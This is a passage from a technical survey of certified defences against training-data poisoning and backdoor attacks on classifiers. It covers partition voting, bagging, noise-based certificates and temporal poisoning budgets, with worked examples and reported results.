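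A label-only attack leaves the inputs unchanged, which can allow a much better learner. Levine and Feizi trained every base classifier on all the training images without their labels, but gave each one only its own share of the labels. With 50 base classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean data was 91%, compared with 70% for their method against general attacks. The best median radius was 392 label flips, while the general method's radius of 9 insertions or deletions covers only four flips. On MNIST the difference was proportionally smaller, at 645 flips compared with 254.

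The label-only certificate holds only if the attacker leaves the images unchanged. Every base classifier is trained on every image, so one altered image might influence all the votes, and the certificate offers no protection in that case. A defender who is unsure whether the images are safe may prefer the radius of four.

### Tampering with the test input as well

A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. A certificate for the training data alone can cover this, but only for one specific image with the trigger already in place. A joint certificate starts from the clean image x and requires

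f_x′(D′) = f_x(D)

for every training set D′ within the training budget and every image x′ within a set distance of x. The defender then doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

Rose and Oprea tested this on MNIST's ones and sevens, allowing the test image and each altered training image to move by up to 1. Their certified accuracy was still above 45% with 2% of the training images altered, or about 260 images. RAB certified almost nothing when more than 0.5% were altered. RAB trains each model on the full dataset, whereas Rose and Oprea train each one on a random subsample, which usually contains few altered images.

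*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that combine changes to the test image with additions and removals of training examples. Its certificate is stronger because it describes the poisoned datasets in more detail. An attacker with 100 changes to the training set can split them in 101 ways, from 100 additions and no removals to no additions and 100 removals. Saxena and colleagues check each split separately and keep the worst result. A single bound for all the splits is weaker because it combines the worst features of several splits, and no actual attack can do that. The poisoning model and the true radius are the same either way, so the whole gain comes from the proof. A budget of R changes requires R + 1 checks.

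### A region instead of a number

Rose and Oprea write their attacker's four limits as a threat vector, (m, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te), for the number of altered training examples, the movement of each one's features, the change to its label and the movement of the test input. For labels, the limit is usually 0 or 1, meaning that the attacker either can't change them or can change them freely. Several earlier poisoning models fit this format:

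| Defence | Altered examples | Movement of features | Label changes | Movement of test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | up to m | none | yes | none |
| Jia and colleagues, modifications only | up to m | unlimited | yes | none |
| BagFlip | up to m | a number of features | optional | limited |

A prediction's robustness region is the set of threat vectors at which the prediction stays the same. The usual radius measures how far this region extends along one axis, with the other entries of the vector fixed.

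For example, suppose ten thermometers all read 21.2 degrees, and a learner uses the readings to predict whether the next day will be "warm" or "cold". It could use either of two rules. The total rule predicts "warm" if the readings add up to at least 200. They add up to 212, so an attacker has to lower the total by more than 12 to change the prediction. The vote rule predicts "warm" if at least five of the ten readings are 20 or higher, so an attacker has to lower six readings by more than 1.2 degrees each. The table shows how many readings an attacker can alter without changing the prediction.

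| Largest change per reading | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 6° | 12° | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rule | all 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Vote rule | all 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If each reading can change by up to 2 degrees, the total rule has the larger radius. At 3 degrees or more, the vote rule does. Two papers would therefore rank the rules in opposite orders if one reported only the radius at 2 degrees and the other reported only the radius without a limit. Readers of the first paper wouldn't learn that a single badly wrong thermometer can change the total rule's prediction, and readers of either paper wouldn't learn that errors of up to 1 degree in all ten thermometers don't change either rule's prediction.

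The region also depends on the choice of axes. Rose and Oprea consider only attackers who replace examples, so their vector has no entry for insertions or deletions and can't represent the 1,365 deletions and 386 insertions in the bagging example. It also can't represent RAB's limit on total movement, because an attacker could spread that movement over every training example.

### Budgets measured in time

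Limiting the number of examples an attacker can change makes sense when each change takes some effort. But as Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, someone who can post one poisoned page can usually post many more. They limit the timing of an attack instead and let the attacker insert or remove any number of examples.

"Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning" proposes bounding an attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If a company collects data for 24 months and an attacker poisons the data from months 18 to 20, the earliness is 7 months and the duration is 3 months, counting the first and last months in full.

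Both budgets rely on the assumption that attackers can't backdate their examples. An attacker can still delay an honest example by blocking it and resubmitting it later. A publication date may be unreliable if the attacker runs the website, but a collector can use the date it first retrieved the page.

The defence trains one base classifier each month and takes a vote among the most recent ones. Suppose 24 monthly classifiers all vote for A. An attack that began within the last 11 months can affect at most 11 of them, so A still wins 13 to 11 at worst. If each classifier trains on one month of data, an attack that lasted 11 months also affects at most 11. But if each trains on the latest three months, poisoned data stays in use for two months after the attack ends, so A is certain to win only against attacks lasting up to 9 months.

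Any attack that began within the last τ months has also lasted at most τ months. A duration limit therefore allows more poisoned datasets than an earliness limit of the same length, so the certified radius for duration can't be larger than the one for earliness. Wang and Feizi ran their experiments on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, which classifiers sorted into 41 news categories. With 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data, a sizable share of predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Six months of data averaged about 16,000 headlines, all of which the attacker could have replaced.

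Even without an attack, a classifier trained on the latest month was only about 54% accurate. The temporal budget also has a weakness, because an attacker can use up many months of it with very little poison. In the proof, one bad headline a month for a year counts the same as a year of nothing but bad headlines. Wang and Feizi suggest combining time with the number of examples, and the same monthly votes can certify both if each classifier trains on only a short period of data.

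### Attackers who adapt during training

Some models are updated continually, for instance with user feedback. An attacker can then watch how the model responds and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for this setting. At each step the learner receives one data point, and with probability ε the attacker chooses it from a set of allowed points. The attacker may know the model's entire history.

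The certificate is an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average gain, such as the model's average loss. A function λ assigns a score to each state of the model. The limit is the largest value, over all states and allowed poisoned points, of the current loss plus the expected change in score. It holds for the long-run average because the changes in score cancel out over time. Any λ gives a valid limit, but a well-chosen λ gives a lower one.

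Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new data point. The clean data points average 0, the attacker can submit values up to 10, and ε is 0.1. The attacker wants the estimate θ to be as high as possible, so the loss is θ. Let λ be 10θ. The expected change in θ at each step is −0.1θ + 0.01z, where z is the attacker's value, so the expected change in λ is −θ + 0.1z. Adding the loss θ leaves 0.1z, which is at most 1. The long-run average of the estimate therefore can't exceed 1, however the attacker adapts, and an attacker who always submits 10 achieves an average of 1.

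Bose and colleagues can compute such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes, and leave other learners to future work. These limits are not certified radii, because the budget is a rate of poisoning, so the number of poisoned points grows without bound, and because a limit on the average loss doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same.

Adaptation alone doesn't invalidate an ordinary certified radius. The invariance condition covers every dataset in P_ρ(D), including whichever one an adaptive attacker produces. This holds if the attacker's total poisoning stays within ρ, the clean examples don't depend on the model's behavior, and the learner ignores the order in which examples arrive. A model that learns continuously from its users may violate any of these conditions.

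## Radii from votes over separate parts of the training data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, gives each training example influence over only one vote out of many. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
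2. Divide each example's number by k and use the remainder to pick its part. With k = 250, an image whose pixels add up to 100,003 goes to part 3.
3. Train one base classifier on each part, separately from the others.
4. To classify an input x, collect the k labels that the base classifiers give it and return the most common one. On a tie, the class with the smaller index wins.

### Why the vote gap gives a radius

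The proof needs two premises. The first is that inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, which follows from how the hash works. The second is the worst-case assumption that once a part has changed, the attacker can choose its base classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with facts about the particular base classifiers.

Suppose an attacker makes ρ insertions and deletions in total. At most ρ parts change, and the classifiers trained on the other parts vote exactly as before. The winning class c therefore loses at most ρ votes, and any rival class c′ gains at most ρ, so c's lead over c′ shrinks by at most 2ρ. Let n_c and n_c′ be the original vote counts, and let t be 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 if it would lose one. Then c still beats c′ as long as

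n_c − n_c′ − 2ρ ≥ t.

This has to hold for every rival, so the certified radius is

⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all the rivals and the brackets mean rounding down. In words, it is half the vote gap, rounded down, after giving one extra vote to any rival that would win a tie.

Suppose 250 base classifiers cast 140 votes for "cat" and 60 for "dog", with the other 50 spread over the remaining classes. After 40 changes, the worst possible count is 100 to 100. If "cat" wins ties, the prediction is still "cat" and the radius is 40. If "dog" wins ties, the formula gives (140 − 61)/2 = 39.5, so the radius is 39.

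The largest possible radius is about k/2. Even if all 250 classifiers vote for "cat", 126 changes could give "dog" a majority, so the radius is 125, or 124 if "dog" wins ties. Using more parts raises this limit, but each classifier then has fewer examples to learn from and is usually less accurate.

The budget here is the symmetric difference, in which replacing an example counts as two changes. This is the right count for an altered image, because its new pixel sum may move it to a different part, which changes two parts. But the pixel sum ignores the label, so a relabeled image stays in the same part and can affect only one vote. Under the general theorem, a radius of 9 guarantees protection against four label flips, but with this hash the same proof guarantees protection against nine.

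### What the proof needs from the implementation

The part an example goes into must not depend on the other examples. Suppose an engineer splits six images by their position in a list, with the first two in part 1, the next two in part 2 and the last two in part 3. If an attacker deletes the first image, the others move up one place, so part 1 now holds the second and third images, part 2 the fourth and fifth, and part 3 only the sixth. One deletion has changed all three parts. If the engineer had instead assigned each image by a hash of its contents, the other five would have stayed in their original parts.

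The parts must not share anything else that an attacker can influence. Levine and Feizi adapted existing training code that scaled every image using constants calculated from the whole training set. Inserting one image would have changed those constants slightly, which would have affected the training of every base classifier. They therefore calculated the constants separately for each part.

A classifier must also vote the same way after retraining if its part of the data hasn't changed, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. They use each part's number as its seed to make the classifiers' mistakes less similar, although using one seed for all the parts gave about the same radii.

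An attacker can calculate pixel sums too, and could design images to land in a chosen part. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which already assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different part and takes a vote from the winner. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* nevertheless suggests a hash that is harder to manipulate. The hash multiplies each pixel value by a randomly chosen weight, adds up the results and takes the remainder after division by a large prime. With two such hashes, the chance that any two of 1.28 million images get the same pair of values was about 10⁻¹⁷. Engineers can then sort the images by hash value, which is faster than comparing them pixel by pixel.

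### The version for label flips

Semi-Supervised DPA, Levine and Feizi's method for label-only attacks, sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn. Label flips can't affect the order, so each image stays in its part. The parts are also equal in size, which a hash can't ensure. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, this method gave a median radius of 645 flips, compared with 606 for hashing.

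A neural network first learns general visual features from all the images, without labels. For MNIST, it does this by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Each base classifier then learns to assign classes from these features, using only the labels in its own part. The features are learned once, and label flips can't affect them. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the classifiers have about 50 labels each, but their average accuracy was 76%, compared with 23% when each learned from only its own 50 images. Each flip changes only one part, so the same vote-gap formula applies, with the radius counted in flips.

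Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case on MNIST's ones and sevens, with 13,007 parts that each contained one labeled image. They first grouped the images into two clusters without using labels. Each part votes for its own image's label if the test image is in the same cluster as that image, and for the other label otherwise. Every test image had a certified radius of 5,952 flips, which implies a vote of 12,456 to 551, and 95.5% of the predictions were correct. The earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues certified fewer than 70% of the images at every reported attack size, the largest of which was 2,000 flips. The radius can be this large because ones and sevens mostly separate into two clusters without labels, so the labels are needed only to determine which cluster is which digit.

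### The original results

The table gives the median radii that Levine and Feizi reported over all the test images. The traffic sign dataset is German and has 43 classes.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Ceiling | Median, insertions or deletions | Median, label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 448 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 9 | 25 |
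| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 125 | 5 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | none | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 50 | 4 | 50 |

A certificate for over 500 arbitrary insertions into MNIST, about 0.8% of the training set, was new at the time. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 covered nine insertions, less than 0.02% of the training set, and splitting the data into more parts lowered that median.

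The label-flip medians for CIFAR-10 with 50 and 250 parts are at the ceiling or one below it. At least half of the test images had almost unanimous votes, so better base classifiers could have increased their radii by at most one. For insertions and deletions on CIFAR-10, the medians are far below the ceiling because the votes were much more divided. Two later methods get larger radii from divided votes.

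### Finite Aggregation

DPA's proof has to allow for the case where every vote an attacker changes was for the winner. In 2022, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* showed that reusing each example in a controlled way to train several classifiers can rule out some of these attacks. If those classifiers disagree about x, some of the votes an attacker could change by altering the example weren't for the winner.

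The method splits the data into kd small parts, where d is a chosen whole number. A fixed rule assigns each small part to d of the kd base classifiers, so every classifier trains on d small parts. With k = 250 and d = 16, there are 4,000 small parts and 4,000 classifiers. Each classifier trains on 16 small parts, which is still 1/250 of the data, and each example still reaches 1/250 of the classifiers.

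Altering one example can change the vote of each classifier trained on it. Each changed vote can reduce the lead of c over c′ by 2 if the classifier had voted for c, by 1 if it had voted for a third class, and by 0 if it had already voted for c′. The defender knows all the votes, so they can add up the possible reductions for each small part. They then sum these totals from largest to smallest and count how many fit within the lead after the tie correction. The radius is the smallest such count over all rivals c′.

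In a small example from the paper, six DPA classifiers cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which leaves the two classes tied with two votes each. If "dog" wins ties, the radius is 0. Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has twelve classifiers, which cast six votes for "cat" and two for each of the other classes. If each small part reaches two classifiers that vote differently, then at worst one poisoned example turns one "cat" vote and one "deer" or "bird" vote into "dog" votes. "Cat" still wins by five votes to four, so the radius is 1.

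The same can happen with larger ensembles. Multiplying the 140 to 60 vote by 16 gives 2,240 votes against 960, a lead of 1,280. If all 16 classifiers that an example reaches had voted for "cat", the example could reduce the lead by 32, and the radius would be 40 as before. But if even the most damaging small part reaches only 12 "cat" voters, along with two "dog" voters and two voters for other classes, an example can reduce the lead by at most 12 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 26, and the radius is at least 49.

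The measured gains were smaller than in this example. With d = 32, certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, 38% of test images got a larger radius than DPA's formula gave for the same classifiers, by an average of 1.18. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, 58% of test images got a larger radius, by an average of 18. The ensemble's accuracy without an attack barely changed, but it needed 32 times as many classifiers.

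The benefit also fades at large budgets. On MNIST with 1,200 parts and a budget of 500, Rezaei and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 31.1% for Finite Aggregation and 32.4% for DPA. Radii this large require nearly unanimous votes, so almost every classifier a training example reaches has already voted for the winner, which leaves little disagreement for Finite Aggregation to use.

### Run-Off Election

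In the original vote of 140 to 60, the other 50 classifiers have no effect on the radius. Run-Off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses them too. A neural network scores every class and votes for the one with the highest score, but its scores also show which of any two classes it ranks higher. In the first round, the base classifiers vote as usual. In the second, every base classifier votes for whichever of the first round's top two classes it scores higher.

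Suppose all 50 of the other votes went to "deer", and 35 of those classifiers score "cat" above "dog". "Cat" then wins the second round by 175 to 75 instead of 140 to 60. It might seem that the radius rises from 40 to 50, but an attacker can also change which classes reach the second round. Suppose that "cat" would beat "deer" by 170 to 80 in a run-off, and that "cat" wins all ties while "dog" wins ties against "deer". The attacker has three options:

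| Attack | Votes to overturn | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" beats "cat" in the second round | 175–75 | 51 |
| "Deer" replaces "dog" in the second round and beats "cat" | 60–50 and 170–80 | 46 |
| "Dog" and "deer" both overtake "cat" in the first round | 140–60–50 | 58 |

An attacker needs only six changes to get "deer" into the second round, and those changes can count towards the 46 needed to win that round. The certificate is based on the attack that needs the fewest changes, so the radius is 45, which is still five more than the ordinary vote gives. In the third attack, the attacker must divide the changes between two classes, and Rezaei and colleagues find the best division by building it up one change at a time.

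The run-off needs no extra training. Applied to DPA's classifiers, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on the traffic signs. At larger poisoning budgets it often beat Finite Aggregation, which takes far longer to train. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours for DPA with a run-off and 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. At very small poisoning budgets the run-off can do slightly worse, because it counts votes from classifiers that favored neither of the top two classes and may not rank those two reliably.

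### Later results and costs

Rezaei and colleagues also tested an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several networks on each part with different random seeds and average their scores. The averaged networks count as one base classifier, so an altered example still affects only one vote. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Networks trained | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 20 |
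|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 16 networks per part, with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 32 networks per part, with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The last row contains the paper's largest improvement, almost 28 points over Finite Aggregation at a budget of 20. Very little of it comes from the run-off, since the same networks reached 47.0% with an ordinary vote. The improvement over 16 networks per part is also surprisingly large, because in the other settings where Rezaei and colleagues doubled the number of networks per part, certified accuracy under an ordinary vote changed by less than one point. It would be worth repeating this experiment before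 relying on the figure.

Voting over parts remains the standard comparison. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues called it the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines DPA with random noise on the test image to cover attackers who change both the training data and the test image. R changes to the training data affect a randomly chosen base classifier with probability at most R/k. If that classifier is unaffected, the noise only has to protect against the change to the test image.

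DPA is less suitable when there are very few examples to divide. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) studied classifiers that adapt a large pretrained model using a few labeled examples. With three poisoned examples, its method had a certified accuracy of 96% on one image benchmark, a relative improvement of 60% over DPA.

The usual objection to voting over parts, made in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), is that a defender may have to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for every prediction, and collect far more data than a single classifier would need. Training doesn't have to be slower, though, because a network that learns from less data can be smaller. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* divided the width of each network's layers by √k, which cuts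 the computation per network by a factor of roughly k. On a version of ImageNet with small images, 16 such networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. The 16 networks took at least five times as long as the single network to classify the 50,000 test images, and accuracy fell from 53% to 18%. With 16 parts, no prediction could have a certified radius above 8, in a training set of 1.28 million images.

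## Radii from random resampling and noise

Deep Partition Aggregation uses a fixed rule to keep each training example out of the training data of most base classifiers. Drawing each classifier's training data at random has a similar effect, because most draws contain no poisoned examples when only a few exist. Adding random noise to the data can also mask an attacker's changes. Both random methods define the prediction as the most likely outcome of a random procedure, so the radius depends on how far an attacker can shift the probabilities.

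### Bagging as a vote over every subsample

Jia and colleagues analyze an idealized version of bagging that takes a vote over every possible subsample of k examples, drawn with replacement from the n training examples. There are n^k such subsamples, counting different orders separately, and this number has 478 digits when n = 60,000 and k = 100. The vote share p_j is the fraction of subsamples for which the model trained on them predicts label j for the input x, and the ensemble predicts the label with the largest share.

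The vote shares depend only on x and the training set, so the invariance condition applies to this ensemble even though each subsample is random. The method is a form of randomized smoothing that leaves most of the training set out of each subsample, instead of adding noise to an image as Cohen and colleagues do.

In the nine-example case, a base classifier with k = 1 learns from a single example and always predicts that example's label. The vote shares are 6/9 for A and 3/9 for B, so the ensemble predicts A.

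### Deriving the radius

Suppose an attacker modifies r of the n examples. A random subsample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. Any list of k untouched examples is equally likely to come from the clean data and from the poisoned data, with probability 1/n^k in both cases, and it produces the same vote. Only the remaining subsamples can vote differently. Their share is

q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k.

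The proof assumes the attacker controls all of these votes. The winner then loses at most q and the runner-up gains at most q, so the prediction cannot change if the gap g between their vote shares is more than 2q.

Insertions and deletions are harder to analyze because they change the size of the dataset from n to some n′, which changes the probability of drawing each untouched subsample. Jia and colleagues find the worst case with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart. Suppose the subsamples that vote for the winning label have a total probability of p_l under the clean data. By the lemma, their total under the poisoned data is smallest if they are the subsamples whose probability falls most, relative to its original value, added in order until their clean probabilities sum to p_l.

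Subsamples containing an example that the attacker removed or overwrote can no longer occur after the attack. Untouched subsamples still can, and their probabilities all change by the same factor, (n/n′)^k. The worst learner for the defender therefore predicts the winner on every subsample that can no longer occur, then on enough untouched subsamples to make up the rest of p_l. It predicts the runner-up on untouched subsamples whose total probability before the attack was p_s, and on every subsample that contains a planted example.

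Let u = max(n, n′) − r, the number of untouched examples. The new shares then satisfy

p_l′ ≥ (n/n′)^k × (p_l − 1 + (u/n)^k),

p_s′ ≤ (n/n′)^k × p_s + 1 − (u/n′)^k.

The prediction is safe if the first bound is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (n′/n)^k and rearranging gives

(n′/n)^k − 2(u/n)^k + 1 < g.

The certified radius is the largest r for which this inequality holds at every n′ from n − r to n + r. A computer can find it by binary search. If the attacker can use only one kind of tampering, the condition becomes simpler:

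- 2 − 2(1 − r/n)^k < g for modifications, where n′ = n,
- 1 − (1 − r/n)^k < g for deletions, where n′ = n − r,
- (1 + r/n)^k − 1 < g for insertions, where n′ = n + r.

Solving these for r gives the three formulas used earlier to compare attacks. Jia and colleagues also subtract two rounding terms from g, because the probability of any set of subsamples must be a multiple of 1/n^k. Chen and colleagues omit these terms and therefore describe their radius as tighter. With n = 60,000 and k = 100, each term is below 10^−477, so the improvement has no practical value.

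For the nine examples with k = 1, the gap is 1/3. The formulas require r to be below 1.5 for modifications and below 3 for deletions and insertions, so the radii are 1, 2 and 2, respectively. These are the true radii if a tie counts as a success for the attacker.

If each base classifier now draws three examples and predicts their majority label, the shares become 20/27 and 7/27. The gap widens to 0.48, but the limit for modifications falls to 0.79 and the certified radius to 0. The true radius is still 1. The proof assumes that one modified example out of three is enough to control a vote, although changing one example often leaves the majority the same.

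### Estimating the vote shares

There are too many subsamples to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues train N models, 1,000 by default, and count their votes. From these counts they calculate a lower bound on the winning label's true share of the vote and an upper bound on the runner-up's.

Suppose all 1,000 models label x as a seven. The true share of sevens could still be slightly below 100%. If that share were p, the chance of a unanimous vote would be p^1000. Jia and colleagues divide a total failure probability of α = 0.001 equally among the ten classes, which gives 0.0001 for each. The smallest p for which p^1000 reaches 0.0001 is 0.9908, which is the lower bound on the winner's share. The runner-up can have at most the remaining 0.0092.

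The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method from 1934, extends this reasoning to votes that are not unanimous. If 950 of the 1,000 models agree, the lower bound on the winner's share is about 0.92. This bound proves a modification radius of only about 325, compared with 357 for the exact 95% to 5% split in the earlier example.

Jia and colleagues use the same 1,000 models for all 10,000 test images, so they divide α by 10,000 as well. The chance that any of the resulting radii is wrong is then at most α. An error occurs when an unlucky set of subsamples makes the vote look more one-sided than it is, and the defender can't tell from the output when this has happened.

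The idealized ensemble also differs from the one a defender would use. At the certified limit, the attacker may have reduced the winner's lead over all possible subsamples to almost nothing. A defender who trains 1,000 new models on that poisoned data could easily get a majority for the runner-up by chance. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids both problems because its certificate applies to the models that actually vote.

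### The ceiling on the radius

Even a perfect base classifier can't give bagging an unlimited radius against modifications. The gap g is at most 1, so r must stay below n × (1 − (1/2)^(1/k)), or roughly 0.69 × n/k. At that point, half of all subsamples contain a modified example. For n = 60,000 and k = 100 the expression comes to 414.4, so the radius can't exceed 414. The need to estimate the shares lowers this further:

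| Evidence for the winning label | Highest modification radius |
|---|---|
| Every possible subsample agrees | 414 |
| 10,000 models agree, α shared among 10,000 test images | 412 |
| 1,000 models agree, one test image | 403 |
| 1,000 models agree, α shared among 10,000 test images | 393 |

Smaller subsamples raise the ceiling on the certified radius but give each model less to learn from. With Jia and colleagues' default subsample size of k = 30 for MNIST, the ceiling is 1,370. For CIFAR-10, where the models need more data, the default is k = 500 and the ceiling is 69. In their experiments, a larger k improved accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack budget grew.

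Bagging has a higher ceiling than Deep Partition Aggregation for the same amount of data per model. Splitting MNIST into 600 parts of 100 images gives a ceiling of 300 insertions, while bagging with k = 100 gives a ceiling of 417. An attacker facing fixed parts may be able to put each poisoned image in a different part. With random subsamples, some poisoned images will land in the same subsample, where the extra ones are wasted.

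With k = 100 and 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified correct predictions for 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples of any kind, or 0.17% of the training set. They improved their results on CIFAR-10 by extracting visual features with a network pretrained on ImageNet, so that each base classifier had less to learn. The CIFAR-10 certificate assumes nobody poisoned the pretrained network.

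### Other ways to select the data

Chen and colleagues prove a more general theorem for any random selection scheme that treats untouched examples consistently. Let the clean dataset D have n examples and the poisoned dataset D′ have m. In the simplest case, sampling from D′ is π times as likely as sampling from D to produce any given subsample of only untouched examples, with the same π for all such subsamples. Let S be the probability that a subsample of D contains an example the attacker removed or altered, and S′ the probability that a subsample of D′ contains one the attacker planted or altered.

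The winner had at least p₁ − S of its share in untouched subsamples, so it keeps at least π(p₁ − S). The runner-up ends up with at most πp₂ + S′. The winner therefore stays level or ahead if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ S + S′/π.

The full theorem also allows the ratio to vary between two constants, π₁ and π₂. For bagging with replacement, π = (n/m)^k, which recovers Jia and colleagues' condition.

Chen and colleagues also apply the theorem to bagging without replacement, where no example can appear twice in a subsample. Each subsample has probability 1/C(n, k) under D and 1/C(m, k) under D′, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. The ratio is therefore

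π = C(n, k) / C(m, k).

The paper prints this fraction upside down, apparently because its appendix leaves out the "1/" in both probabilities. The corrected condition for the gap is

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1 + C(m, k)/C(n, k) − 2 × C(max(m, n) − ρ, k)/C(n, k)

for every m from n − ρ to n + ρ.

The error makes no difference for modifications, since m = n and π = 1 either way, but for insertions it can produce a false certificate. For example, four training examples give six possible subsamples of two. If four of these pairs vote for A and two for B, the gap is 0.33. After an attacker inserts one example, there are ten pairs, four of which contain the new example. The attacker can make all four vote for B, which then wins by six to four. The correct condition requires a gap of 0.67, so it does not certify the prediction. The inverted ratio would require a gap of only 0.24, so it would certify the prediction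 even though one insertion can change it.

The third scheme is binomial selection, in which each example enters a subsample independently with probability k/n, so subsamples vary in size. On MNIST's ones and sevens, with an average of ten examples per subsample, its certified accuracy reached zero at 868 poisoned examples, compared with 857 for bagging with replacement and 855 for bagging without replacement. On harder tasks, which need larger subsamples, the three schemes performed almost identically.

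### Hiding the poison with noise

The certificate for bagging treats a vote as lost whenever its subsample contains a poisoned example. Adding noise can preserve some of those votes when the attacker can make only limited changes.

To defend against label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each label at random with a fixed probability, then train on the whole dataset. The defence predicts the label that x would receive most often over all the random flips. A few deliberate flips have little effect because the training labels already contain many random ones.

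Suppose there are two classes, the defender flips each label with a probability of 40%, and 90% of the noisy training sets lead to the prediction A. If an attacker flips one label before the defender adds the noise, the share of noisy training sets in which that label has its original value falls from 60% to 40%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case learner predicts A whenever the label has its original value, which accounts for 60 of A's 90 percentage points. The other 30 come from training sets in which the label has the opposite value. Under attack, the 60 points shrink to 40 and the 30 grow to 45, so A still has at least 85%. After two flips, it has at least 77.5%. It keeps a majority for up to ten flips, so the certified radius is 10.

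This calculation does not depend on the size of the training set. If the defender flipped 49% of the labels instead, the same 90% vote would give a radius of about 1,000. But the learner would then have to reach a 90% vote after training on labels that are almost random, which is possible only when the classes are easy to separate.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided training thousands of models by using least-squares classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effect of random label flips on such a sum has a simple bound. Rose and Oprea describe the resulting certificate as efficient but loose.

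RAB adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image. Its radius comes from Cohen and colleagues' formula, applied to the entire training set instead of a single image. Because this radius limits the total distance the images move, the noise level σ must grow with the square root of the number of altered images.

On MNIST's ones and sevens, 2% of the training set is 260 images. If an attacker moves each of them and the test image by a distance of 1, the combined Euclidean distance is about 16. To certify against this with a vote of 99% to 1%, RAB would need a σ of about 7. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this much noise would make the images unrecognizable. At σ = 1, the higher of the two levels that Rose and Oprea tested, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models can certify against only about seven altered images.

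BagFlip combines bagging with noise by drawing a random subsample and then randomly changing the features and labels of its examples. If the subsample contains c altered examples, each with up to s altered features, then at most c × s features differ from the clean version. The Neyman–Pearson calculation depends only on that number, so Zhang and colleagues can group the subsamples by c instead of examining each one. The method treats a label as one more feature, so it can certify label changes only if labels and features have the same number of possible values, as with two classes and black-and-white pixels.

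### One method for many combinations

BagFlip's calculations rely on one particular kind of noise. A defender who wants a different kind or a different limit on the attacker would normally have to derive a new certificate by hand. Rose and Oprea's method, published in October 2026, builds the certificate from separate parts for the subsampling, the noise and the attacker's limits.

It measures the attacker's influence with f-divergences, a family of formulas for the difference between two probability distributions P and Q. Each one takes the ratio of P to Q at every outcome, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result under Q. With f(u) = |u − 1|/2, the result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If the total variation distance between the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data is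 at most τ, no vote share can change by more than τ, so a gap above 2τ guarantees that the prediction stays the same. For plain bagging against modifications, τ is the share q of subsamples that contain a modified example, which gives the same radius as Jia and colleagues' formula.

With noise, τ can be much smaller than q. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each base classifier draws 100, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1. An attacker alters 100 examples, moving each by at most 0.5 and leaving the labels alone. The subsamples fall into groups according to how many altered examples they contain:

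| Altered examples in the subsample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
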